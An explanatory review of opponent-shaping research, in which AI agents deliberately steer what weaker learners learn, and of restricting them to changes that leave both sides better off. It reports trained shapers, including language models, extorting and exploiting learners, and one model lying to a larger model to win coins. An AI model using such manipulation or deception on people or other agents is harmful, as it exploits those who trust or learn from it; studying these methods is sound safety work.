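# Limiting capable AI agents to shaping weaker learners in ways that leave both better off

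## What is shaping a learner, and what would limiting it to Pareto improvements mean?

Opponent shaping is a family of machine-learning techniques in which one agent, the shaper, chooses its actions partly for their effect on what another agent, the learner, learns. The learner may be another AI system or a person. The techniques come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error in an environment they share with other learners. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the approach and uses the word "opponent" only for convenience, since the two agents' interests may partly coincide.

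A shaper can teach a stubborn partner to cooperate, which benefits both, or train a partner to keep handing over value. *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an article from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, covers both uses. An obvious limit is to let such an agent bring about only Pareto improvements, meaning changes that leave no party worse off and at least one better off. Defining this limit precisely takes some work, because "worse off" needs a point of comparison, and nobody can observe what the learner would have earned without the shaping while it is going on.

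### Learning as part of the game

A naive learner improves its own payoff while treating the other party as a fixed part of the environment. A shaper drops that assumption, a step that *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes as a change of paradigm for reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online curriculum, defines a shaper as an agent that looks for the best response to the other party's learning algorithm rather than to that party's current policy (its rule for choosing actions).

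The curriculum's example is two friends choosing between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. One prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky. If they go together, the friend who prefers that concert gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they split up, both get 0. If the Stravinsky lover always chooses Stravinsky, a friend who learns from experience never receives a reward for choosing Bach, and settles on Stravinsky.

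The standard test bed is the prisoner's dilemma, played over and over. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, used these payoffs, with the shaper's listed first:

| | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Shaper cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Shaper defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But players who both defect get 1 point each, instead of the 3 each they would get by both cooperating.

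In their experiments, both players were copies of the same small language model. Each trial had five blocks of 20 rounds. The learner's parameters changed after each block to raise its payoff per block. The shaper's parameters changed only at the end of the trial, to raise its total payoff over all 100 rounds. Each shaper update therefore covered five learner updates, and the shaper's score included any effects of early play on later play.

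Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, had already given this structure a formal shape. They treat it as a game on top of the game, in which a single move is a whole block. Write φ for the learner's parameters and ψ for the shaper's. Between blocks a naive learner takes a small step uphill on its own payoff,

φₜ₊₁ = φₜ + α ∇R(φₜ, ψₜ),

where R is the learner's payoff for the block, ∇ gives the direction in φ that raises it fastest, and α is the size of the step. The shaper picks each ψₜ so as to maximise the sum of its own block payoffs from the first block to the last. The method of Foerster and colleagues looks only one step ahead: the agent evaluates its payoff against the policy the learner will have after its next update. Lu and colleagues call this myopic, and their own matrix-game experiments run over 100 updates.

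The long view matters because shaping can lower the shaper's score in the current block. Suppose a learner begins by defecting in every round. A shaper that also defects collects 20 points a block. A shaper that cooperates first and then copies the learner's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat, loses the opening round and collects 19, so an agent that cared only about the current block would never play tit-for-tat.

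But the learner now earns only 23 points if it defects throughout a block (4 once, then 1 nineteen times), and 60 if it cooperates throughout. A learner that experiments therefore has a reason to drift towards cooperation, and once it gets there the shaper also earns 60 a block. If the drift takes two blocks out of five, the shaper ends with 19 + 19 + 60 + 60 + 60 = 218 points and the learner with 226. Each would have ended with 100 if the shaper had defected throughout. Real learners change more gradually than this, but the shaper still accepts a small loss now to change what the learner learns.

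### The restriction, stated formally

Let π be the shaper's way of playing across the whole sequence of blocks. Let S(π) and L(π) be the expected payoffs per round of the shaper and the learner, and let S₀ and L₀ be their baselines, the payoffs they would have had without the shaping. The restricted shaper then solves:

maximise S(π) subject to L(π) ≥ L₀ and S(π) ≥ S₀.

The result is a Pareto improvement if at least one of the two inequalities is strict.

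The default baseline is independent learning, in which both parties are naive learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues measured a baseline payoff of 1.00 for each player, because both learned to defect. Foerster and colleagues had found the same tendency with much simpler learners. Tit-for-tat is easily a Pareto improvement over that baseline. Unrestrained shaping in the same game is not, because it gave the shaper close to 4 but left the learner with close to 0.

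Nearly all the restraint comes from the learner's inequality, which sets a minimum for the learner's payoff. A shaper that can imitate a naive learner can always get S₀, so maximising its own payoff already satisfies the shaper's inequality. That second inequality matters when the shaper has another aim, such as the learner's welfare, for which it might accept a lower payoff.

The floor is easy to confuse with individual rationality, an older condition from game theory. Individual rationality requires that a party do at least as well by taking part as it could guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two conditions require the same minimum payoff, because the learner can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting and its independent-learning baseline is also 1.

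Individual rationality and the Pareto floor differ in Chicken, another game that Garcia Segura and colleagues used. Two drivers head for each other. If both swerve, they get 2 each. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 3. If they crash, each gets -5. A driver can secure 1 by always swerving. When two naive learners play, some runs end with one driver dominant and some with the other, and each averaged 2.00, which is the learner's baseline. A shaper that always goes straight teaches the learner to swerve and leaves it with 1, which satisfies individual rationality but is a point below that baseline. The Pareto floor can also be the laxer of the two, because a learner that plays badly when left alone may have a baseline below what it could have secured.

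### What the definition leaves open

The formula doesn't specify how to choose the baseline L₀, and that choice can determine whether shaping counts as leaving both agents better off. Suppose the learner always cooperates, while the shaper cooperates in half the rounds and defects in the other half. The shaper averages 3.5 and the learner 1.5. If the baseline is independent learning, which gives each agent 1, both have gained. But if the two agents had already learned to cooperate before one of them acquired the ability to shape, the baseline is 3 each, and the same payoffs are a gain of 0.5 for the shaper and a loss of 1.5 for the learner. Independent learning is a practical baseline because a researcher can measure it by rerunning the experiment with a naive learner in place of the shaper, though outside a laboratory someone has to estimate it.

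The floor could apply to the expected payoff or to the payoff each learner actually gets. A shaper that leaves half its partners with 3 and the other half with 0 meets the expected version, because the average of 1.5 is above the baseline of 1. But half of those partners are worse off. Requiring the floor to hold in every run is much stricter, and it is unclear which run without the shaper each one should be compared with. In Chicken, the learner would have ended with 3 in some runs without the shaper and 1 in others, so a shaper that always leaves it with 1 harms it badly in the first case and not at all in the second.

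The horizon matters for a similar reason. If a learner cooperates throughout and a shaper cooperates for two blocks and then defects, the learner averages 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0 a round in the first five blocks. Its overall average is then 1.2, which passes. After two more blocks the average is 0.86, which fails, so the choice of end date can change the verdict. The verdict can also depend on whether payoffs earned during learning count. Garcia Segura and colleagues took their figures from 100 games played after training had finished, so their 1.00 leaves out what the players earned while learning.

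A change can also be a Pareto improvement for the two players but bad for everyone else. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) discusses two sellers who would both profit from high prices, although each does better in any one round by posting a low one. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A pricing algorithm that taught its rival to keep prices up would leave both sellers better off than competition would, but buyers would pay more. Whether the constraint should protect buyers depends on whose payoffs should count, and the two-player formula counts only the sellers'. The formula also takes payoffs as given, which is reasonable for a matrix game but much less so for a person whose preferences change during the interaction.

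### Regret and Stackelberg value

The Pareto floor compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned if the shaper had been absent. The mathematical theory of learning in games mostly compares that payoff with what the learner could have earned by moving differently while the other party's moves stayed the same.

External regret is how much more the learner would have earned with its best single action. In 20 rounds of mutual cooperation the learner earns 60. Had it defected every time against those same 20 cooperative moves, it would have earned 80, so its external regret is 20. Because defecting always earns one point more, external regret in this game equals the number of rounds in which the learner cooperated. But the other party's moves would have changed if the learner had defected. Against tit-for-tat, defecting throughout earns only 23. So a learner that is doing well here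 has high regret, and an algorithm that drives its regret per round towards zero will end up defecting. Regret is useful for measuring how well a learner adapts to a given sequence of moves, but it doesn't measure harm.

Swap regret is how much more the learner would have earned by consistently replacing each action with another, for instance by playing B every time it actually played A. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that with only two actions a learner without external regret has no swap regret either, so an example of the gap needs at least three. Here is theirs, with 0.1 in place of an arbitrarily small number, and the shaper's payoff first:

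| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the shaper plays Top for 50 rounds and then Bottom for 50, against a learner that always picks the action with the best running total. The learner plays Left for the first 50 rounds and builds up 5 points. When the shaper switches, Left loses the learner a point a round, so after five more rounds its total is back to 0. It then plays Right for the last 45 rounds and finishes with 0. Playing Left throughout would have earned −45, and playing Middle or Right throughout would have earned 0, so its external regret is zero. But Middle would have earned it 1 in each of the 45 rounds in which it played Right, so its swap regret is 45.

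The Stackelberg value is the most a player can earn by committing to one fixed strategy to which the other responds optimally. In Chicken it is 3, because if one driver commits to going straight, the other's best reply is to swerve. In the three-action game it is 0. If the shaper plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner answers with Middle and the shaper loses 2 points a round. With any other mixture, no reply gives the shaper more than 0 on average. The shaper beat this value by switching from Top to Bottom midway, while the learner was still acting on old totals. The switch earned it 2 points in each of 45 rounds, or 0.9 a round over the whole game.

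For the prisoner's dilemma, the answer depends on what counts as a strategy. In a single round, the learner defects against any commitment, so the Stackelberg value is 1. If the shaper can commit to a rule for a whole block of 20 rounds, it can commit to tit-for-tat. The learner's best reply is then to cooperate for 19 rounds and defect in the last, which gives the shaper 57 points, so the Stackelberg value of the longer game is at least 2.85 a round. Results about the single-round game therefore do not necessarily apply to agents that react to each other's moves within a block.

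The Stackelberg value measures only the shaper's earnings. In Chicken, a shaper that gets exactly its Stackelberg value leaves the learner with 1, below the baseline of 2. Capping a shaper at that value is therefore a different protection from a Pareto floor.

### What makes a learner the weaker party

In this setting, a learner is weak relative to the agent shaping it, and the two can have the same general ability. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave both sides the same model, but the sides differed in the stretch of play they learned from, the information they had and when they updated.

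Shorter foresight is probably the most important of these. The learner optimised over 20 rounds and the shaper over 100, so a sacrifice that brought a gain two blocks later could improve the shaper's score but not the learner's. Foresight is also relative, so a shaper can itself be the weaker party. Lu and colleagues trained their long-horizon shaper to exploit agents that used the one-step shaping method of Foerster and colleagues.

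The shaper also had more information. The learner saw only the last pair of moves, while the shaper also had a running count of every outcome in the trial. To test how much this mattered, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far. In the prisoner's dilemma, both still ended at 1.00. In Chicken, the better-informed player got 2.60 against 1.38, but only 1.00 against 3.00 when the researchers relabelled the other player's moves, which changed its starting habits. Extra information alone did not produce shaping. However, the learner's count went back to zero after each block while the shaper's carried over, so the test cannot separate the effect of a longer memory from that of a longer horizon.

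A learner that adapts quickly is easier to shape, because a shaper can only use changes in the learner that happen within the span it optimises over. The learner in these experiments updated five times for every update of the shaper. If it had needed a thousand blocks to respond to anything, a shaper whose trial ended after five would have had almost nothing to work with.

A predictable learner is even easier to shape. Many common algorithms are what Deng and colleagues call mean-based, meaning they almost always play the action with the best running total so far. The shaper can predict the learner's next move from these totals, and it controls how they change. In the three-action game, the shaper could have worked out before the first round that the learner would stop playing Left after round 55.

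## What does a capable agent do to a weaker learner when nothing restrains it?

An unrestrained shaper moves the learner towards whatever behaviour gives the shaper the highest payoff. In most of the games researchers have tried, this leaves the learner worse off than it would be without the shaper. In a few, the best outcome for the shaper is also the best for the learner, and both gain. The same algorithm can produce either result, depending on the game's payoffs.

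### From one predicted update to many observed ones

The method of Foerster and colleagues, which they abbreviate to LOLA, works by calculus. If the learner's next naive step, Δφ = α ∇R(φ, ψ), is small, the shaper's own payoff S after that step is roughly

S(φ + Δφ, ψ) ≈ S(φ, ψ) + Δφ · ∇S(φ, ψ),

where ∇ again refers to changes in φ. The last term is positive when the learner's next step helps the shaper. Because the step depends on ψ, the shaper can work out how to change its own play so that the learner's next step helps it more.

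The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 illustrates this. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. Suppose the learner cooperates with probability p, and the shaper cooperates with probability q after the learner has cooperated and r after it has defected. The learner's average payoff is then 1 + 3(r + p(q − r)) − p, which rises with p only if q − r is more than one third. The learner therefore learns to defect if the shaper ignores its moves (q = r) and to cooperate if the shaper copies them (q = 1, r = 0). LOLA's extra term rewards the shaper for widening the gap between q and r. When Foerster and colleagues trained two LOLA agents against each other, both ended up playing tit-for-tat.

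LOLA needs the learner's parameters, or an estimate of them, as well as second derivatives, which are noisy. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) adds that the computing resources LOLA needs grow with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

In 2022, Lu and colleagues removed the need for derivatives with a long-horizon shaper called M-FOS. It learns by trial and error from the updates it observes, without access to the learner's learning rule. The learner starts afresh in each trial, so the shaper can practise on any number of copies.

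In one test using the prisoner's dilemma, players got −1 each if both cooperated and −2 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.98. When a LOLA agent, which shapes its opponent one step ahead, played a naive learner, the agent got −1.30 and the learner −1.52, so both did better than two naive learners. M-FOS, which shapes over a long horizon, got −0.51 but left the learner with −2.14, worse than the average for two naive learners.

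The learner scored −2.14, less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS pushed the score that low by exploiting how slowly the learner adapted. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between plain defection and a policy that made cooperation worthwhile again. The learner changed its policy only a small step at a time, so the policy was always somewhat out of date.

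Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by showing the learner the shaper's next policy and giving it a thousand gradient steps to find its best reply. M-FOS still scored −0.71, and its play was now close to an extortionate strategy, in which the shaper's gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple, greater than one, of the learner's gain.

M-FOS also exploited a neural network in the Coin Game, where two players move around a small grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Two naive learners averaged 4.25 points each when playing each other. Against M-FOS, the naive learner's score fell to −24.62, while M-FOS's rose to 44.26. M-FOS had taught the learner to take coins of its own colour more often, but did not do the same itself.

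Later work has mostly reduced the computation shaping requires or changed what the shaper acts on. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, simplified M-FOS so that a single network both plays the game and does the shaping. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) introduces a method that acts on the other agent's beliefs instead of its parameters. The shaper's reward determines whether it informs or deceives. The method improved behaviour in controlled games with partly shared interests, but it was sensitive to training settings in richer games with hidden roles.

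### Language models as shapers

Garcia Segura and colleagues were the first to try opponent shaping with language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about two billion parameters. The researchers trained them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Each trial consisted of five 20-round episodes, played in five parallel games, and training lasted 200 to 300 cycles. The shaper's prompt included a line of text giving its running count of outcomes.

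They repeated each shaping experiment with five random seeds. These are the average payoffs per round after training:

| Game | Baseline for each player | Shaper | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner did almost as badly as it could. The gap between the shaper's payoff of 3.96 and the learner's 0.10 implies that the learner cooperated against a defecting shaper in about 97% of rounds. It would have earned ten times as much by always defecting. The two players' combined payoff still doubled, from 2.00 to 4.06, so this outcome would have passed a check on total welfare.

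The shaper's cooperation rate started high and fell sharply during training. It then levelled off, high enough to keep the learner cooperating, before declining slowly until the shaper was taking nearly everything.

The middle phase fits the arithmetic above, since a learner gains from cooperating as long as the shaper responds strongly enough. The last phase is harder to explain, because by then the learner would have earned more by defecting. One plausible explanation is that it was cooperating nearly every time, so it collected very few examples of what defection would bring. The 0.10 comes from the end of this process, and the learner's average over all of training was presumably higher, since the shaper had cooperated more in the earlier phases.

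Starting out less likely to cooperate hardly helped the learner. When Garcia Segura and colleagues set its initial chance of cooperating to roughly 75%, 50% and 25%, its final payoffs were 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07, respectively. The shaper had to keep cooperating for longer against learners that started out less cooperative, but it exploited them almost as fully in the end. The results held when the researchers reworded the prompt or listed the actions in reverse order.

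In Chicken, the shaper began swerving less often early in training, and the learner gave way. The combined payoff stayed at about 4, so everything the shaper gained came from the learner. The learner lost the chance it had in the baseline to become the dominant driver.

Matching Pennies is a game in which one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses a point if they don't. Two naive learners finished roughly even. The shaper won almost every round, with the pair alternating between both playing heads and both playing tails. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so no Pareto improvement is possible, and a shaper restricted to such improvements could not have taken anything.

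### When self-interest is enough

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 each if they both hunt the stag and 1 each if they both hunt hares. If they split up, the one hunting hares gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If your partner hunts the stag with probability s, you earn an average of 4s by hunting the stag and 1 + 2s by hunting hares, so the stag is the better choice only if s is more than one half. Two naive learners that both start out hunting the stag less than half the time therefore push each other towards hares. The baseline's average payoff was only 1.30 because 90% of its runs ended that way.

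Every run with a shaper ended with both players hunting the stag. The shaper was maximising its own payoff, as in the other games. Garcia Segura and colleagues had not given it any stake in the learner's payoff, unlike in a modified prisoner's dilemma where they raised its reward for mutual cooperation. A shaper that can tolerate some early losses can keep hunting the stag until the learner finds that joining in raises its own payoff, and after that neither has any reason to stop.

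The shaper's highest payoff is 4 in both games, but it gets 4 in the Stag Hunt only when the learner also gets 4, and in the prisoner's dilemma only when the learner gets 0. So the Stag Hunt result shows that unrestrained shaping can be a Pareto improvement, but it gives little reason to expect one in a game where the shaper could do better still by leaving the learner worse off.

### Extortion as the best reply to a naive learner

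In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found that agents that take the other player's learning into account learn to extort naive learners. Even agents that started out always defecting did so. The players repeated the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely, and the researchers calculated payoffs exactly instead of estimating them from sampled games, so the result does not depend on sampling error.

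Meulemans and colleagues then trained recurrent neural networks on a finite version of the game, where the shaper had to learn from sampled play. A naive learner updates on a whole batch of games at once, so a move by the shaper in one game slightly changes how the learner later plays in all of them. They derived a training rule that gives the move credit for all these later effects. Shapers trained with this rule defected little in the early episodes, while the learner was becoming more cooperative, and exploited it towards the end. Shapers trained with the M-FOS rule, which gave too much weight to the current episode, defected from the start and earned less reward.

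*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes extortion as the "optimal strategy" against a naive learner. That is right if "extortion" is used loosely. A learner that plays well against a strictly extortionate strategy earns at least the payoff for mutual defection, but Lu and colleagues and Garcia Segura and colleagues both saw learners end up with less. The most profitable strategy against a slow learner seems to include periods of plain defection.

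Weis and colleagues also showed that an agent can be open to this treatment even if its parameters never change. Many modern models with fixed parameters still adapt to what they have seen in the current interaction, which researchers call in-context learning. The team trained a small model of this kind on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents with random fixed habits. Each opponent had one probability of cooperating in the first round and another for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The model learned to infer an opponent's habits from the early rounds and switch to the best reply.

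The researchers then froze the model's parameters and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to extort the model, pushing it into cooperating on unequal terms. An extorted player can still earn more than it would from mutual defection, so this shows an unfair split and not necessarily a loss. But it means that freezing a model's parameters before deployment is not enough to protect it if it still adapts to its partner as they interact.

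Meulemans et al. and Weis et al. both found that when two agents that have learned to extort are trained against each other, the pressure each puts on the other can lead both to cooperate. In Meulemans et al.'s experiments, though, groups of only such agents, with no naive learners to train against, stayed in mutual defection.

A standoff between equals can also end badly for both. In the version of Chicken that Lu and colleagues used, each driver lost 100 points in a crash, and two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because both kept driving straight to make the other swerve. In any case, a weaker learner can't apply this kind of pressure, so it can't protect itself that way.

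A shaper that exploits a learner can still leave it better off than other shapers would. Meulemans and colleagues also tested CleanUp-lite, in which two players pick apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Players can also "zap" each other, which freezes the victim for a while. Their shaper got the naive learner to do more of the cleaning and less of the zapping. Both the shaper and the naive learner earned more than when the shaper was trained by older methods. This comparison does not include a baseline in which nobody shapes the learner.

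### How far the results carry over to larger models

The experiments of Garcia Segura and colleagues used a single small model in two-player games with two actions per player. Every move was a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces, so the shaper couldn't make promises or threats, or explain what it was doing. Language might make shaping easier, or it might help the learner recognize what the shaper is doing. The Coin Game and CleanUp-lite are richer environments, but the agents in them were small networks that didn't use language.

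Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters, using a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training reinforces an action when it turns out better than average for the agent. Advantage Alignment adds a term that reinforces actions that help the other party if the agent has recently been doing well, and actions that hurt the other party if the agent has been doing badly.

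In Trust-and-Split, one of their test games, two players exchange messages and then propose how to divide some coins, which are often worth ten times as much to one player as to the other. Pairs of agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning took what they could and averaged 27.5 a round, while pairs trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6. A new naive learner trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate.

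This result is more encouraging than those with M-FOS, probably in part because the Advantage Alignment agents trained against current and earlier versions of themselves. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes a similar effect of training partner in M-FOS, which commonly exploits naive learners when it trains against them but learns to reciprocate when it trains against another M-FOS agent. Even so, the Advantage Alignment agents took the larger share from partners that always cooperated. The method was also unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo3 7B, broke down.

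The same team also trained a Qwen model by ordinary reinforcement learning against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that they ran with little reasoning. The small model's earnings rose as the large one's fell. Sometimes the small model falsely claimed that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and the large model accepted this. This is exploitation, but it isn't evidence of shaping, because the trick works within a single round whether or not the large model learns from one round to the next.

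Timing helps to distinguish shaping a learner from outplaying it. Shaping works through changes in the learner, so an advantage already present in the first round must come from something else. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played six games in groups of five, for ten rounds each. In every round, the models made a private plan, publicly announced what they would do, and then acted. In mixed groups, some models treated the announcements as binding and others did not, which created payoff gaps from the first round. The study involved no training, and the gaps persisted for all ten rounds. Some models were outplaying others, with no sign that they had changed what the others learned.

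But models of this size do adapt within an interaction. In one of the games, diners split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each to order the expensive dish. When all five players were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, they broke their announcements every time in the first round but only 6% of the time in the second. Shi and colleagues caution that the drop might reflect sensitivity to the prompt rather than real strategic learning. If it is learning, it is the kind of adaptation that Weis and colleagues' new agent learned to exploit, but none of these experiments trained a shaper against a model that large.

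## Does giving the shaper a stake in the learner's welfare make its influence beneficial?

Most of the shapers in the previous section exploited their learners, because nothing in their objective counted what the learner lost. The simplest remedy is a prosocial term, a part of the objective that rewards the shaper for the learner's payoff. If S and L are the two payoffs, the shaper now maximises

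U = S + wL,

where the weight w is the value it puts on a point for the learner, relative to a point for itself. At w = 0 this is the unrestrained shaper again. At w = 1 the shaper maximises the sum of both payoffs.

### How large the stake has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the four outcomes are now worth this much to the shaper:

| Outcome | Shaper's payoff | Learner's payoff | Value to the shaper |
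|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3w |
| Only the learner cooperates | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Only the shaper cooperates | 0 | 4 | 4w |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 + w |

Against a learner that cooperates, exploitation is worth 4 to the shaper and mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 3w, so the shaper prefers cooperation only if w is above 1/3. For example, cooperation is worth 3.6 when w = 0.2 and 4.5 when w = 0.5.

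*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same threshold by studying contracts in which each player keeps a share of its own points and gives the rest to the other. In this game, cooperating becomes the better choice for both players once each keeps less than three quarters. A player that keeps three quarters of its own points and receives a quarter of the other's values the other's points a third as much as its own.

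The weight can also be too high. If w is above 3, then 4w is more than 3 + 3w, so the shaper's objective is highest when it cooperates and the learner defects.

### Losing the reason to punish

Against a learner that defects, defecting is worth 1 + w to the shaper and cooperating is worth 4w, and these are also equal at w = 1/3. The threshold is the same in both cases because cooperating lowers the shaper's own payoff by 1 point and raises the learner's by 3, whatever the learner does. So any weight that stops the shaper from exploiting a cooperator also makes cooperating its better single-round reply to a defector.

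This is a problem because a shaper that always cooperates teaches a naive learner to defect. The shaper then gets 0, down from its baseline of 1. The combined payoff doubles from 2 to 4, but this isn't a Pareto improvement, because the shaper is worse off.

A far-sighted shaper may still punish the learner to teach it to cooperate. In the earlier five-block example, tit-for-tat got the learner to cooperate after two blocks, and the shaper ended with 218 points and the learner with 226. If the shaper had cooperated unconditionally, it would have ended with 0 and the learner with 400. At w = 1, the shaper counts the learner's points equally with its own, so punishing is worthwhile because it yields a total of 444 rather than 400.

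But if the learner takes three blocks to stop defecting, tit-for-tat gives the shaper 177 points and the learner 189. A shaper with w = 1 values this outcome at 366, so it would do better by its own standard to let the learner keep defecting. A shaper with w = 0.5 would still punish, because it values tit-for-tat at 177 + 94.5 = 271.5 and unconditional cooperation at 200.

A shaper that cares more about the learner is therefore less willing to teach it. At w = 1, a block of tit-for-tat against a defector loses the shaper 38 units of value compared with being kind, and a later block of mutual cooperation gains it 40. At w = 0.5, the loss is 9.5 and the gain is 50. A weight somewhat above 1/3 works better than equal concern for a shaper that has to teach a slow learner.

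### What trained agents did

Garcia Segura and colleagues gave their language-model shaper a different kind of stake by raising its reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and leaving its other rewards unchanged. The bonus applies only when both players cooperate, so defecting is still the better reply to a defector because it earns 1 rather than 0.

Every run ended in mutual cooperation, and the learner's average payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86. The shaper averaged 5.88, including the bonus. These two figures imply that both players cooperated in about 95% of rounds, which gave the shaper roughly 3.0 in the original payoffs. Both players ended up with nearly three times their baseline. With the ordinary reward, the same training method had left the learner with 0.10.

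This is good evidence that the shaper's reward can determine whether shaping helps or harms. It is less useful as a guide to choosing that reward, because the researchers had to know in advance which outcome was good for both players. That is obvious in a game with four outcomes, but much less obvious in a negotiation.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, which is the case w = 1. They report in a footnote that this moved the game's Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. They don't give payoffs, but settling there would leave the shaper with 0 and the learner with 4, which fails the Pareto test on the shaper's side. Their trials had five blocks, and by the arithmetic above, punishing at w = 1 raises the shaper's total reward only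 if the learner starts cooperating within about the first half of them.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, do give numbers for a similar failure. Their agent can't see the other player's rewards. Instead, it predicts how the other player will respond to each of its own moves, and then works out what it would earn itself if it were in the other's position. It adds this estimate, multiplied by a weight, to its own expected payoff. The researchers paired this agent with a learner trained by PPO, the algorithm behind the naive learners of Garcia Segura and colleagues, in three games:

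| Game | Two PPO learners (average for each) | Kind agent | PPO learner facing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.0 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Stag Hunt | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 7.0 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gains an extra 2 and the other loses 2. Each player is therefore tempted to undercut the other.

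In the Stag Hunt, both players did better than two PPO learners. In the other two games, the learner gained but the kind agent's average fell below that baseline. In the prisoner's dilemma, the kind agent averaged 0.7, which was 0.3 below the baseline. Its scores varied a lot between runs, so that shortfall might be noise, but the gap between 0.7 and 3.7 is far too wide to be noise.

### Making the stake depend on how the learner behaves

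A shaper that helps the learner whatever it does gives the learner no reason to change. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, make this criticism of agents with built-in concern for the group. They propose agents called Reciprocators, which are rewarded for returning favours and harms.

A Reciprocator first estimates the influence of each move, meaning how much better or worse off it left the other player than that player would have expected on average. It then keeps a running balance:

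new balance = old balance + (learner's influence on the shaper) − (shaper's influence on the learner).

In each round, the shaper receives a bonus equal to the existing balance times the influence of its move on the learner. The balance therefore works like a value of w that changes during play and can become negative.

Suppose both players in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game have been cooperating half the time, and only immediate payoffs count. Cooperating gives the other player 3 points where the average is 1.5, so its influence is +1.5, and the influence of defecting is −1.5. If the learner defects while the shaper cooperates, the balance goes from 0 to −1.5 − 1.5 = −3. In the next round, the shaper's bonus is −4.5 if it cooperates and +4.5 if it defects, so it defects in retaliation. If the learner cooperates in that round, the balance returns to −3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 0, and the shaper has no further motive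 to punish.

Zhou and colleagues tested this in the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Lu and colleagues used, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and two naive learners average −1.98. When a Reciprocator played a naive learner, it averaged −1.03 and the learner −1.06, so both improved on −1.98 by nearly the same amount. In the same tournament, M-FOS, the long-horizon shaper from the previous section, averaged −0.65 against a naive learner and left the learner with −1.88. M-FOS also scored slightly higher than the Reciprocator when the two played each other, −0.98 to −1.06.

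These figures come from exact calculations. When the agents learned from sampled games instead, the Reciprocator's behaviour cycled. Once the learner cooperated reliably, the learner's moves were no longer better than expected, so their measured influence shrank towards zero and the bonus faded. The Reciprocator then mainly pursued its ordinary payoff and began to exploit the learner. The learner responded by defecting more, which restored the bonus and led both agents back to cooperation. A learner in this position may do well on average, but it has no protection while it is being exploited.

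The method also depends on weights that Zhou and colleagues picked by hand to balance the bonus against the ordinary payoff, and the agent has to see the other player's rewards. The method did carry over to the Coin Game, where the naive learner came to take more coins of its own colour and both players earned a positive reward.

Morri and colleagues get a similar effect by switching between two policies. The first adds the other player's estimated payoff to the agent's own, and the second subtracts it. The agent starts with the first policy and tallies how much payoff it has lost because of the other player's moves, compared with what it would expect from a cooperative partner. When the tally passes a threshold, the agent punishes the other player by using the second policy for a fixed number of steps, then returns to the first.

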